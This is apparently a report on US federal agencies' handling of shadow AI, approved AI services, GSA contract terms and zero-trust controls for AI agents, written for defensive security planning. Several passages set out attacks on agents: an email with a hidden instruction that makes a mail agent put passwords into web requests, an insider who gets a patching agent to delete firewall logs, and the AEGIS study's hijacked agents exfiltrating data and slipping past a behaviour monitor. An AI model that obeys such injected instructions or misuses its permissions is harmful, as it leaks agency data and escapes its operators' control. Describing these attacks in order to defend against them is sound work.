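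| Entry found, no sign of the tool | The use hasn't started, has ended, or runs where the agency has no sensor | Ask the contact named in the entry to demonstrate it |

The case in the last row will be common, since FedScoop reported that most uses in the 2025 inventory were still in pilots or earlier stages. Agencies had to submit that inventory by 22 December 2025, so a team working in December 2026 is checking against a list almost a year old, unless its agency has kept it up to date.

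In December 2023, GAO recommended that 15 agencies complete or correct these inventories. The total has since risen to 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). Netskope puts the one-year increase at 105%, but the headline of the article it cites gives 70%. The figures probably differ because the 2024 count began at about 1,700 and later additions brought it to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. Growth from the later figure was 69%. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA, whose list had grown unusually fast. None of these totals measures shadow AI, since an office that hides a tool from its security team is unlikely to report it to OMB.

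### How common unapproved use is

The most direct figure is from Butler (2026), who reported in *Shadow AI in government* that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in all sectors. Both numbers come from a March and April 2026 survey by Butler's employer, Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants.

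The 27% does not describe US federal staff. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) covers 1,816 people in 62 countries who work in law, tax, audit, accounting, compliance, risk and global trade. Some work for governments, but neither publication reports how many do or how many of those are American. If there were 200 government respondents, the margin of error would be about six percentage points even in a random sample. Government workers in other countries and professions may also behave differently from US federal staff.

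Self-reports can understate or overstate unapproved use. People who fear discipline may deny using a tool, while people whose employer has never published a list of approved tools may report unapproved use that their employer would have allowed. A yes can also mean anything from asking a chatbot for a synonym once to uploading case files every day. The survey is good evidence that unapproved use is common among professionals, including some in government, but an agency can't use it to determine its own rate or how much sensitive data has left.

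Butler also cites a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey in which 43% of AI users had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. This is closer to what a security team wants to know, but the survey covered AI users in general, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as sensitive.

*From Policy to Practice*, a Netskope-sponsored survey by Market Connections and GovExec, drew on 275 IT and security leaders in federal civilian and defence agencies. Netskope reports that 28% described their combined security tools as prepared to support expanded AI adoption. Among defence department respondents, the figure was 9%. Only 31% said they had high or complete visibility into shadow AI, and 24% had real visibility into AI use through programming interfaces.

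These numbers are security leaders' opinions about readiness and don't measure the same thing as the 27%, though people sometimes quote them together. The respondents may want larger budgets, and the company that published the numbers sells a solution. "Prepared" also has no fixed meaning, so a demanding security chief may answer no where a complacent one answers yes. Still, security leaders have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance in front of their peers. When most of them report that they can't see shadow AI well, it is reasonable to believe them and to doubt any agency's official count of zero unapproved tools.

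### Blocking, supplying and allowing under monitoring

Once the team has a list, it can block AI services by default and grant exceptions, supply an approved service, or leave some public services open and watch how people use them. Most agencies will need a mix of these approaches.

Blocking is the fastest option to set up. The agency blocks AI sites at its DNS resolver or proxy and asks anyone who needs one to apply for access. Butler argues that bans tend to push use further out of the agency's view, and Forrester recommends blocking "judiciously (if at all)" for the same reason. This is plausible, since most staff carry phones they could use instead, but neither source measures the effect. Forrester relies on the history of shadow IT, and Butler offers no evidence.

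The argument also doesn't account for the size of a leak. A contracting officer who can't open a chatbot on an agency laptop may well retype a paragraph on a phone, but is much less likely to retype a 200-page bid. A block is therefore more effective against bulk transfers than against snippets, but the agency can no longer see the snippets that still leak. An agency could test this trade-off itself by running the same anonymous survey before a block and again three months later.

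Exceptions tend to weaken a blocking policy. Each one should name a person, a purpose, the kinds of data allowed and an end date. Seniority is a poor reason to grant one. CISA's acting director uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT under such an exception.

Staff have less reason to use unapproved AI tools if their agency supplies an approved one. But supplying one costs money, and the reviews can take months, during which staff keep using whatever they have. Forrester cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which 72% of federal respondents said their agency had made an AI tool available, and warns that unapproved use, or shadow AI, persists even where an approved tool exists. The approved tool may be worse than the free one, or may lack a feature such as transcription. If usage figures show that hardly anyone opens an approved chatbot, it isn't replacing the unapproved tools.

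Public AI services under monitoring are suitable for work with information that the agency has already released. A press officer who uses one to shorten a published report discloses almost nothing. Monitoring protects more sensitive information poorly, because it normally detects a transfer after the provider has received the text. According to Netskope, a 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees CUI, also applies the handling rules for CUI and classified information to AI without exception.

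Most civilian agencies do best to supply a service first and then block its unapproved competitors by default on machines that handle CUI. If an agency blocks first, its staff spend the months before the service arrives learning to work around the block. Monitored access can remain for public information, with a set date for the team to review it. A quick review for small, low-risk tools, which Forrester also recommends, keeps staff from relying mainly on exceptions to get work done. The contracting officer's bid evaluation should go only to a service whose authorisation covers CUI. If the agency has none, the officer has to summarise the page without AI.

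### What an approved service changes

An approved service may run the same model that the public uses, but its account, records and contract are different.

Agency sign-in gives the agency control of staff accounts, so when someone leaves, it can close the account and keep the chat history. A former employee who used a personal account could keep a year of work conversations, and the agency would have no technical way to delete them.

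The business or government edition of a service usually gives administrators an audit record of who used it and when, and sometimes of the prompts and answers. The team should confirm which records its licence includes before it approves the service. Without the prompts and answers, an investigator may learn that the officer used the service at 10:14 but not whether the conversation contained the bid.

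Contract terms cover what happens to the data afterwards, and three words in them are easy to confuse:

- Retention is how long the provider keeps copies of prompts, files and answers. Chat history, security logs and backups may each have their own period.
- Training means using the text to adjust the model's internal numbers. A provider can promise not to train on prompts and still retain them for years.
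- Deletion is the removal of retained copies, at the customer's request or when the contract ends. It may not reach a model that has already trained on the text.

Experts GAO convened for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the persistence of data in AI systems among the main privacy risks, because data can be hard to extract once it is there. A promise not to train on an agency's data is therefore more useful if the agency gets it before employees start using the tool than after data has leaked.

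A court can override an AI company's promises about how long it keeps data. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order affected consumer accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. A federal employee who deleted a chat from a personal account that summer could not assume that OpenAI had erased it.

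Agencies can also ask providers to delete too much. Some prompts and answers are federal records, which agencies must keep by law, and Butler points out that freedom-of-information and retention rules were not designed for outside AI platforms. If a provider deletes everything immediately, the agency needs to save its own copy first.

These terms determine who holds the data and on what conditions, but they do not stop an approved assistant from reading a folder that too many people can open or from following an instruction hidden in an email.

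### FedRAMP, USAi, OneGov and GenAI.mil

Most commercial cloud services used by civilian agencies go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. An assessor checks each service against security requirements. Agencies can reuse the results, but each must still decide whether to authorise its own use. In August 2025 GSA announced that FedRAMP would prioritise AI services built for routine use by federal staff, through a faster and more automated process called FedRAMP 20x.

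FedRAMP grades services as low, moderate or high according to the harm a failure could cause. Federal rules set moderate as the minimum protection for the confidentiality of CUI, so a low authorisation isn't enough for a bid evaluation. The authorisation also applies to a defined set of components and may not include a feature the vendor added recently. As Netskope points out, an application can be authorised when its AI capability is not. The team should look up the exact edition in FedRAMP's public marketplace and then ask the vendor in writing whether the model and the AI feature fall within the authorised boundary.

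USAi, a GSA platform launched in August 2025, lets agencies compare models from several companies on their own tasks before buying one. Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates prices on behalf of the whole government. The programme's first AI offers, also in August 2025, included ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year and Google's Gemini for Government for less than 50 cents.

An agency that accepts a OneGov price still has to authorise the system, because the price is not a security approval. The prices were introductory. GovCIO Media & Research reports that GSA intends to extend the discounted agreements, but a team should know when its own agreement ends. If the budget can't cover the full price, several thousand people who have learned to draft with a chatbot will lose it on the same day, and some will open personal accounts.

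An agency can lose a service as abruptly for political reasons as over price. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a March 2026 article by the law firm Burr & Forman, refers to the government's "very public breakup" with the AI company Anthropic, in which agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. An agency can handle such a change more easily if it has approved a second service and can export its data from the first.

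The Department of Defense supplies approved AI tools through its own platform, GenAI.mil. It launched the platform in December 2025 with Gemini for Government as the first model, for use with both CUI and public information. Five months later, only 9% of defence respondents in Netskope's survey called their security stack prepared for more AI. A department can supply an approved chatbot to millions of people while its security staff doubt that they can monitor the agents, connectors and coding tools that come next.

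### M-25-22 and GSA's contract clause

In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-22, its memorandum on buying AI, on the same day as its companion, M-25-21. M-25-22 repeats the ban on using government data to train commercial models without consent and, according to GAO's summary, adds two privacy requirements. When an agency buys AI that will handle personal information, or a contractor uses such AI, the contract must ensure compliance with privacy law. The agency must also involve its senior privacy official from the planning stage.

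GSA has turned some of these principles into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. After two public drafts in 2026, GSA issued the clause in the autumn as a "class deviation". This is a departure from its existing regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) gives the effective date as 19 October. GSA also planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which many agencies buy, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

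The clause covers chatbots, assistants and agents that the government buys and that process government data. The June draft exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), but the issued version expressly includes document and productivity tools, provided the language model is a material feature. This closes a large gap, because an assistant inside a word processor can read as much as a chatbot and usually attracts less scrutiny.

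Several terms matter to a security team:

- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including the ones a user accepts by clicking.
- The contractor must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours, and must give notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards.
- Companies that host or support the service may have access to government data only as far as the contract requires.
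- The government can suspend use of the model at any time.

The clause also defines "government usage context" as records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is planning. A year of one office's questions could qualify. Vendors have traditionally regarded usage data as their own, so the definition gives agencies language to cite if a vendor claims these records.

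The team needs to read the issued text closely for deletion terms, because the March draft was not binding and GSA later rewrote much of the clause. The draft required vendors to keep government data separate, delete it when the contract ended and certify the deletion in writing, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026).

The clause applies only to GSA's contracts, so it doesn't cover a free account or a service that an agency bought another way. Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts but don't have to, and the first OneGov offers were signed more than a year before it took effect. It also doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A consultant who summarises an agency's files with the firm's own chatbot could fall outside it, and the agency would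 then depend on the contract's other data-protection terms. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found relief among people who had commented on the drafts, but also continuing worries about how the clause would work in practice.

### Privacy gaps in OMB's guidance

A service can pass its security review and still raise privacy problems. An assistant that combines an address from one file with a medical appointment from another may reveal something that neither file contains, without any data leaving the agency.

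GAO found in March 2026 that OMB's guidance gives agencies too little help with AI's privacy risks. GAO had convened 12 experts, who identified 10 privacy risks and 13 challenges in dealing with them. GAO judged that OMB could reasonably address 10 of the challenges. It found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two of these, on workforce skills and on expanding AI systems with privacy protections in place, and partly addressed the other eight. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI by late December 2025, but did not specify which privacy risks those policies should consider.

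OMB doesn't explain how to conduct a privacy impact assessment for an AI system, how to store sensitive data so that an AI application can't reach it, or which technical tools would help. It also hasn't set measures that agencies could use to tell whether their protections work. GAO recommended that OMB fill these gaps through new guidance or by having agencies share what they know, but OMB did not comment.

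GAO compared documents with a list of expert concerns, so the finding doesn't show that any agency has mishandled personal data. Its standard for "fully addressed" was also generous. OMB met it on workforce skills largely because its memorandum tells agencies to train and recruit people, which doesn't show that they have done so. But older evidence suggests that agencies want more guidance. In 2022, privacy officials at 20 of 24 large agencies told GAO that they found it hard to apply privacy requirements to new technologies such as AI, and 13 of them blamed a lack of federal guidance or of expertise.

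Without waiting for OMB, an agency can use the experts' list to ask, before approving a tool, whether the tool could identify people in supposedly anonymous data, whether someone could use the data for a purpose other than the one the agency collected it for, and whether the people concerned would know. The E-Government Act of 2002 already requires an assessment before an agency buys technology that handles identifiable information. A chatbot that staff adopted on their own has probably never had one, so the team should tell both the privacy office and the Chief AI Officer about each tool it finds.

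## Applying zero trust to people and AI agents

After an agency approves an AI service, the agency's systems must still decide, for each request, who may open the service and what the service may read. The federal reference for these decisions is *Zero Trust Architecture*, which NIST issued in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. The publication predates ChatGPT by more than two years, but its term for the party requesting access, "subject", already covered applications and other non-human entities as well as people.

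### How the access decision works

1. **Request.** A subject asks for a resource, such as a file store or an application. A policy enforcement point, the component that lets requests through or stops them, holds the request and passes it on.
2. **Evidence.** The policy engine, which makes the decision, collects information about the subject, the device, the resource and current threats.
3. **Decision.** The engine applies the agency's rules, grants or denies access, and logs the result.
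4. **Enforcement.** A component called the policy administrator carries out the decision. It issues any credential the session needs and tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection.
5. **Re-evaluation.** The engine can reconsider during the session, for example after a set time, when the subject asks for something new, or when its behaviour changes. The administrator can then pause the session for a fresh sign-in or end it.

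Some of the evidence comes from the request itself, which shows what software the subject is using and its patch level. An identity database holds the subject's attributes and privileges. An inventory holds the device's expected state, which the engine compares with the state it observes. Each resource has minimum requirements, such as multi-factor sign-in or no connections from overseas. NIST wants those responsible for the data and those responsible for the work to write these requirements together.

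Agencies can evaluate the evidence in different ways. A criteria-based rule requires the subject to meet every condition. Under a score-based rule, the engine adds up the weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold for the requested resource. A low score might let someone read a file but not change it.

The engine can also evaluate each request alone or consider the subject's recent history. NIST prefers using history where the agency's equipment allows it. In its example, a personnel officer normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the number suddenly passes 100, an engine that keeps a history can raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request alone may approve them all.

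An enforcement point cannot control what happens behind it. NIST compares the space behind it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and is trusted. A smaller space limits what an intruder can reach, so NIST advises placing enforcement points as close as possible to each resource.

### An analyst opens an approved chatbot

An agency usually can't install its own enforcement point inside a commercial chatbot. Instead, it can control access through its own sign-in system by having the chatbot redirect all users there. NIST considers this kind of identity-driven approach a good fit for cloud services that don't accept a customer's security components.

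An analyst opens the chatbot, and the sign-in system holds the request. The analyst inserts a smart card and types a PIN, which meets the chatbot's requirement for a phishing-resistant sign-in. The policy engine confirms that the account is active, belongs to a group that may use the chatbot and has no warnings. It also confirms that the laptop is in the agency's inventory, has its latest patches and is running EDR. The engine then approves the request, the sign-in system issues a token for the session, and the chatbot opens.

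If EDR detects malware on the laptop at eleven, the engine can withdraw its approval. How soon that takes effect depends on the chatbot. Some cloud services react within minutes, while others accept the token until it expires. The security team should test how quickly the chatbot cuts off access before relying on this control.

The approval covers only the chatbot. Under NIST's principles, access to one resource doesn't automatically grant access to another, so access to the analyst's mailbox requires a separate decision.

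### An agent asks to read the analyst's mailbox

Suppose the analyst also uses an agent that reads new email overnight and prepares a to-do list. The agent runs on its vendor's servers. Three weeks ago the analyst approved a connector, and the mail service issued a token. At two in the morning the agent presents the token to the mail service's programming interface, which is the enforcement point for the mailbox. The policy engine now has much weaker evidence:

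| Evidence | Analyst opening the chatbot | Agent reading the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | A named employee | The analyst's account, perhaps with the name of the vendor's application |
| Proof of identity | Smart card and PIN, a moment ago | Possession of a token; the analyst signed in three weeks ago |
| Device | Agency laptop in a known state | Vendor's server, about which the agency has no live data |
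| Scope of the request | One application | "Read mail", whatever the task |
| Normal behaviour | Months of working hours and habits | Bulk reading at night |
| Re-evaluation | Device checks during the session and regular new sign-ins | Often none until the token expires or someone revokes it |

The engine can establish that the analyst may read the mailbox, but not whether this program should read these messages for this task. Some mail services record the application separately and let administrators restrict it, so the team should check what its own service offers.

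An agent's past behavior is also a poor guide to whether its current activity is legitimate. The security team would want to know if a person read 300 messages in a minute in the middle of the night, but this agent does so every night. If the team tunes the alerts to ignore bulk reading, an attacker who steals the agent's token can read in bulk without triggering them.

In 2020, NIST warned that software agents that help run security systems might face weaker authentication requirements than people do, such as a fixed key instead of a multi-factor sign-in. It also called how these agents authenticate themselves an open issue.

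The three-week-old approval is another weakness. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide from CISA, Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and other partners, describes a hypothetical attack that exploits permissions nobody rechecks. An agent handles customer-support tickets, and an attacker takes over a scheduling component that the organisation added without much review. The agent keeps using stored access decisions, so the attacker reaches account-management functions that should have required a fresh check.

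Agencies can supply much of the missing evidence by changing how they identify AI agents, what they allow those agents to do and how they label data. Assigning each change to one of the five pillars in CISA's maturity model takes some judgement.

### A separate identity for each agent

When an agent signs in as an analyst, the system logs its actions under the analyst's name, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent or the analyst deleted a message. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments and talks with industry, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. The identity pillar of zero trust covers the remedy.

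ASD's ACSC and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal", which the identity system recognises separately and which has its own keys or certificates. The agency keeps a registry of approved agents, refuses access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly compares it with the agents actually running. The security team's register of AI tools is a good starting point for this registry, but one product may need several entries because two offices can run the same agent with different permissions.

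An agent's identity should also show whom the agent is working for. NIST points to existing standards for this, including OAuth 2.0, which many services already use to delegate access, and SPIFFE, which issues identities to software. With a suitable setup, the mail service can record that the mail agent read a message on the analyst's behalf. The agency can then switch off the agent without locking out the analyst.

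Coding agents are harder to separate from their users because they often run on a developer's laptop under the developer's account. NIST suggests running them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and programs an agent can reach. Sandboxing falls partly under the devices pillar because the agency has to configure the laptop as well as the account.

Some agents create other agents to do parts of a task. ASD's ACSC recommends that every delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, so that an investigator can trace an action back to the person who started it. For systems that combine several language models, *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating every model's output as potentially malicious until the system has verified it.

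### Short-lived credentials

A static API key works for anyone who holds it. NIST notes that developers often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that the keys tend to give broad access to a service. A long-lived token can grant narrower access, but a thief can still use it.

The joint guide, also under its identity pillar, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. The mail agent would receive a token at two in the morning that stopped working ten minutes later, so someone who found it in a log the next day could not use it. NIST also recommends tying tokens to a secret key that the agent keeps, so that a copied token is useless on its own. The policy engine can also recheck the agent, the analyst's account and the task each time the agent needs a new token.

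Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works, but they do much less against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can request another token.

### Permissions narrower than the user's

The analyst can read, send and delete ten years of email. The agent needs to read yesterday's messages. An agency can express the right limit as an overlap:

*agent's permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the agency has approved the agent to do ∩ what the task needs*

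The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. Leaving out the last two gives the mail agent the analyst's full access. Leaving out the first makes the agent a "confused deputy", which people with fewer rights than the agent can use to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

ASD's ACSC gives an example of that mistake. An organisation lets an agent write to any file on its computers so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, although the insider isn't one of the IT staff allowed to delete them.

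The identity pillar covers granting permissions, and the applications and workloads pillar covers enforcing them, since the mail service has to refuse a request for older messages. Many services can't yet limit access this precisely. They offer permissions such as "read all mail" or "send mail", with no option for one day's messages. NIST lists newer specifications that allow more detailed permission requests, but says vendors and standards are still evolving. In the meantime, an agency could copy suitable messages to a separate mailbox and give the agent access only to that mailbox.

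The joint guide recommends that a central policy decision point check identity and authorisation for every request. It also advises organisations to expand an agent's access in stages and to withdraw some of it after failures. Taking away the mail agent's ability to send messages would remove one way for data to leave. Outbound allowlists, which belong to the networks pillar, can restrict its other connections.

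### Approval for consequential actions

Some of the permissions an agent needs allow risky actions. ASD's ACSC wants a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could classify a harmful action as routine.

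If an AI agent asks for approval too often, its user may start approving requests just to make them stop, which defeats the purpose of asking. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone sign-in prompts until the person gives in and approves one. It mentions approved "flight plans" as one possible remedy, where the user agrees to a planned set of actions at the start instead of approving each one separately.

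These recommendations are compatible if the agency requires approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. The mail agent doesn't need approval for each message it reads, but it should need approval to send anything outside the agency. The approval screen should show the actual recipient, text and attachments. If it shows only the agent's summary, an attacker who has misled the agent may be able to make the summary look harmless.

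An agent may also ask its user for information during a task, and NIST warns that it could request a password this way. Staff therefore need a rule against typing credentials into an agent's question box.

The approval step belongs to the applications and workloads pillar because the application has to hold the action until someone responds. Deciding who may approve which actions is part of governance, which applies across the pillars.

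### Data labels that retrieval respects

An assistant that answers questions from an agency's files first searches for relevant passages and then gives them to the model. Permission to open a file doesn't settle whether an AI tool should process it. The analyst may be entitled to read a bid evaluation that the agency doesn't want in this particular service. A label on the file, such as a CUI marking, lets the search software apply both tests:

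1. The software finds passages that match the question.
2. It removes any from files that the user can't open.
3. It removes any whose labels the AI tool isn't authorised to handle.
4. It sends the rest to the model and carries their strictest label over to the answer.

The filtering has to happen before the text reaches the model. Telling the model to keep a passage secret is much less reliable, because the model already has the text and a clever question may get it to reveal the passage.

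This work belongs to the data pillar, and agencies may find it the slowest of these changes. In June 2026, ATARC, a non-profit that brings together government and industry technologists, published *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, a summary of a private discussion among senior federal officials and practitioners. Participants described gaps in how agencies classify and tag data, which make it harder to control access and handle sensitive information properly in AI systems. The report doesn't name agencies or give figures, so readers can't tell from it how large the gaps are.

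If the software excludes unlabelled files, the assistant may find almost nothing, but including them will give it access to some sensitive ones. An agency can start with a few well-labelled collections, such as published guidance and approved procedures, and add mailboxes later, since people rarely label ordinary email.

Read strictly, the joint guide would keep the agent out of most federal mailboxes. In the introduction, ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In the conclusion, they make the less strict recommendation to start with low-risk tasks. The guide isn't binding on agencies, but a security team that connects an agent to CUI should record why it departed from the stricter wording.

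### NIST's unfinished guidance and GAO's audit

Agencies that want a federal standard for agent identity will have to wait. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in February for comments on a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk by one of its authors, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and still accepts new ones. The title of the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

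NIST has also begun to adapt its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, for AI. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", each of which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of AI use, with separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. These could have more influence than a blog post or a concept paper, because agencies already have to choose their controls from the catalogue. Where no final overlay exists, each agency has to adapt the controls itself.

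Giving every agent an identity also requires an agency to know which people and programs are already using its systems. GAO found weaknesses in this area in its November 2026 audit of 22 civilian agencies' zero trust plans. It made 40 recommendations to the 17 agencies that had not fully addressed federal guidance. Thirteen agreed with their recommendations, and four neither agreed nor disagreed. Officials cited limited staff and money among their reasons for falling short.

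Several of GAO's recommendations concern basic inventories. GAO told the Departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to fully address NIST's step of identifying the actors in their IT environments. It also told Health and Human Services to do the same for its assets and to document a department-wide zero trust plan.

These recommendations don't mention AI agents, so any connection is an inference, but a reasonable one because NIST's step covers service accounts and other non-human subjects as well as people. A department without a full list of these subjects will probably struggle to list its agents. But a department may have a better list than its plan suggests.

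NIST expects incomplete inventories to cause a visible failure, in which the policy engine refuses legitimate requests because it lacks information. An agent that uses an employee's token can cause a less visible failure, because the engine treats the agent's request as the employee's and allows it.

### A misled agent passes every identity check

Suppose the agency makes all these changes. The mail agent has its own identity, a ten-minute credential, read access to one folder and no authority to send email. One of yesterday's messages contains an indirect prompt injection, a hidden instruction to look for passwords and include them in the agent's next web request. The agent presents a valid credential and requests messages it is allowed to read, so the policy engine approves. The engine checks the agent's identity and permissions, which the attacker has not changed.

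Prompt injection is the main limit of applying zero trust to agents. ATARC's participants listed it among the risks that extend beyond traditional zero trust designs, and called agent governance "nascent". ASD's ACSC also warns that actions taken under a trusted agent's identity produce logs that look legitimate, which can delay detection.

The changes are still worth making, because they limit how much a misled agent can take. The attacker in this example can get at most the contents of one folder, instead of the ten years of email that a broad connector would have exposed. An engine that considers history may also detect when the agent starts requesting unusual messages, but it won't detect an attack that stays within the agent's normal work.

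### Checking behaviour as well as identity

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose checking what an agent does after it has passed the identity checks. The researchers, from Texas Tech University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, designed their system for supercomputers, where many users share storage and processors. They call the threat a "hijacked authorized agent". Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

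1. Before the agent starts, the user or the site sets out what its task requires: which files it may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A template or a language model can help to write this profile. AEGIS signs it and ties it to the job.
2. Software in the operating system's core records when the agent opens files, moves data, makes connections or starts programs.
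3. Every second, the computer sends a signed record of this activity to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile.
4. The verifier also looks across agents. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, it can raise an alert about a possible hidden channel.
5. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent, removes its access to files, suspends the job, or ends it and revokes the credentials.

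The researchers tested the complete AEGIS detection system on one supercomputing node against four kinds of attack. One attack hid instructions in shared data, and another put them in a temporary folder that different users' jobs could read. A third used a compromised tool, and in the fourth, several agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after about half a second.

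That is fast, but a median of 50 to 519 bytes of data, depending on the attack, had already left. Losing that much of a research dataset matters little, but 50 bytes can hold a password or an access key. AEGIS therefore limits a leak instead of preventing it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers also compared AEGIS with other defences on recorded versions of the four attacks. Network DLP, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two. Analytics that examined one agent at a time caught none, and AEGIS caught all four. The results support combining several kinds of evidence, but the researchers chose the attacks and built the comparison tools themselves. Four attacks are also too few to predict how AEGIS would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

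Another test in the paper weakens the case for relying on behaviour profiles alone. AEGIS has an optional list of known injection patterns, which is off by default. When the researchers removed that list in the controlled tests, AEGIS missed the compromised tool. An attacker controlled the agent, but its actions broke none of the remaining rules.

False alarms matter as much as missed attacks, because a security team will switch off a system that keeps stopping legitimate work. AEGIS raised no alerts during six ordinary workflows with a total of 42 actions. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the actions were independent, an actual false-alarm rate of about 7% per action could produce the same result, and a busy agent takes thousands of actions a day.

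The computing overhead looks manageable. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time at the one-second setting. In a test that only read files, reads took 28% longer, which the researchers regard as a pessimistic upper bound. They simulated larger deployments of up to 500 agents but didn't run them on a real cluster.

AEGIS depends on a good profile, and on an operating system and job scheduler that the attacker doesn't control. It would suit a coding agent on an agency server better than the analyst's mail agent, which runs on a vendor's computers where the agency can't install monitoring software. Li and colleagues suggest that AEGIS could extend to cloud-hosted agents but haven't tested it on them.

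An agency could apply the principle by listing which folders the mail agent should read, how many messages it should open and which services it should contact, and then comparing the mail service's audit log with that list. This would catch an agent that searched the whole mailbox, but not one that followed a hidden instruction to leave an urgent message off the to-do list, because that agent would have read the expected messages and contacted the expected services.

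## Inspecting and limiting what is sent to AI services

Identity checks and access permissions don't prevent an authorized agent from putting a password into a web request, or an authorized officer from pasting a bid evaluation into the wrong chatbot. To stop such leaks, the agency has to inspect text before it leaves or restrict where it can go. Inspection suits people, who may type anything into a few services. Agents often have jobs narrow enough that someone can list the places they need to contact, so restricting destinations suits them better.

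### Four places to read a prompt

| Place | Decryption needed | What it can read | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | Yes, by intercepting the connection | Prompts, files and replies from any program, on sites the agency chooses to decrypt | Exposes unrelated private traffic; breaks some programs |
| Browser | None | Typed and pasted text, uploads and the account in use | Can read other pages too; may fail when a site changes its layout |
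| Device | None | Files and copied text, often with the original's label and location | Can slow or crash the machine; sees little of what people type |
| Proxy in front of the model | Only of connections made to the proxy itself | The whole request from an application or agent, and the reply | Delays replies while it checks them; a failure stops every application behind it |

To inspect an encrypted prompt, a gateway intercepts the connection between the browser and the chatbot. The agency first installs its own root certificate on each laptop. When a laptop's browser tries to connect to the chatbot, the gateway presents a certificate it has made in the chatbot's name, which the browser accepts because it trusts the agency's root certificate. The gateway decrypts the prompt, checks it and sends it to the chatbot over a second encrypted connection.

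An attacker who takes over the gateway, as Young warned could happen, may even be able to impersonate other websites to the agency's laptops. The NSA published an advisory on managing the risks of such inspection, and CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encouraged administrators to apply it. Some software also rejects the substitute certificate, including developer tools that keep their own list of trusted certificates. If a website requires the officer's smart card to sign part of the connection itself, the sign-in fails because the gateway can't produce the signature. The agency has to exempt those sites from inspection, and it will usually want to exempt banks and health insurers for privacy. The delay that inspection adds is normally small compared with the seconds a model takes to answer.

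OMB lets agencies decide whether to decrypt traffic for inspection. FedRAMP (2023) repeats its position that current policies "neither require nor prohibit" such decryption. For traffic that stays encrypted, OMB recommends analysing metadata, such as destinations and volumes, which FedTech's *3 Steps to Take When Moving Away from Network-Centric Architecture* (2022) calls sufficient for incident response. Metadata may be sufficient for an intrusion in which a laptop contacts a known hostile server, but not for a chatbot leak, because a bid evaluation and a published report of the same length produce much the same metadata. A reasonable compromise is to decrypt only connections to listed AI services, which leaves most private browsing encrypted but misses any unlisted service.

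Some older monitoring tools avoided interception by decrypting a copy of the traffic with the server's private key. In *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) explain why this fails with TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS 1.3 protects past sessions even if someone later compromises the server, and the way it does this interferes with passive decryption. According to NIST's *Now Available*, the final guide shows how to monitor traffic again for application servers in data centres that an organisation controls. It could therefore help an agency that hosts its own model, but it doesn't help with prompts sent to an outside provider, because the agency doesn't have the provider's keys.

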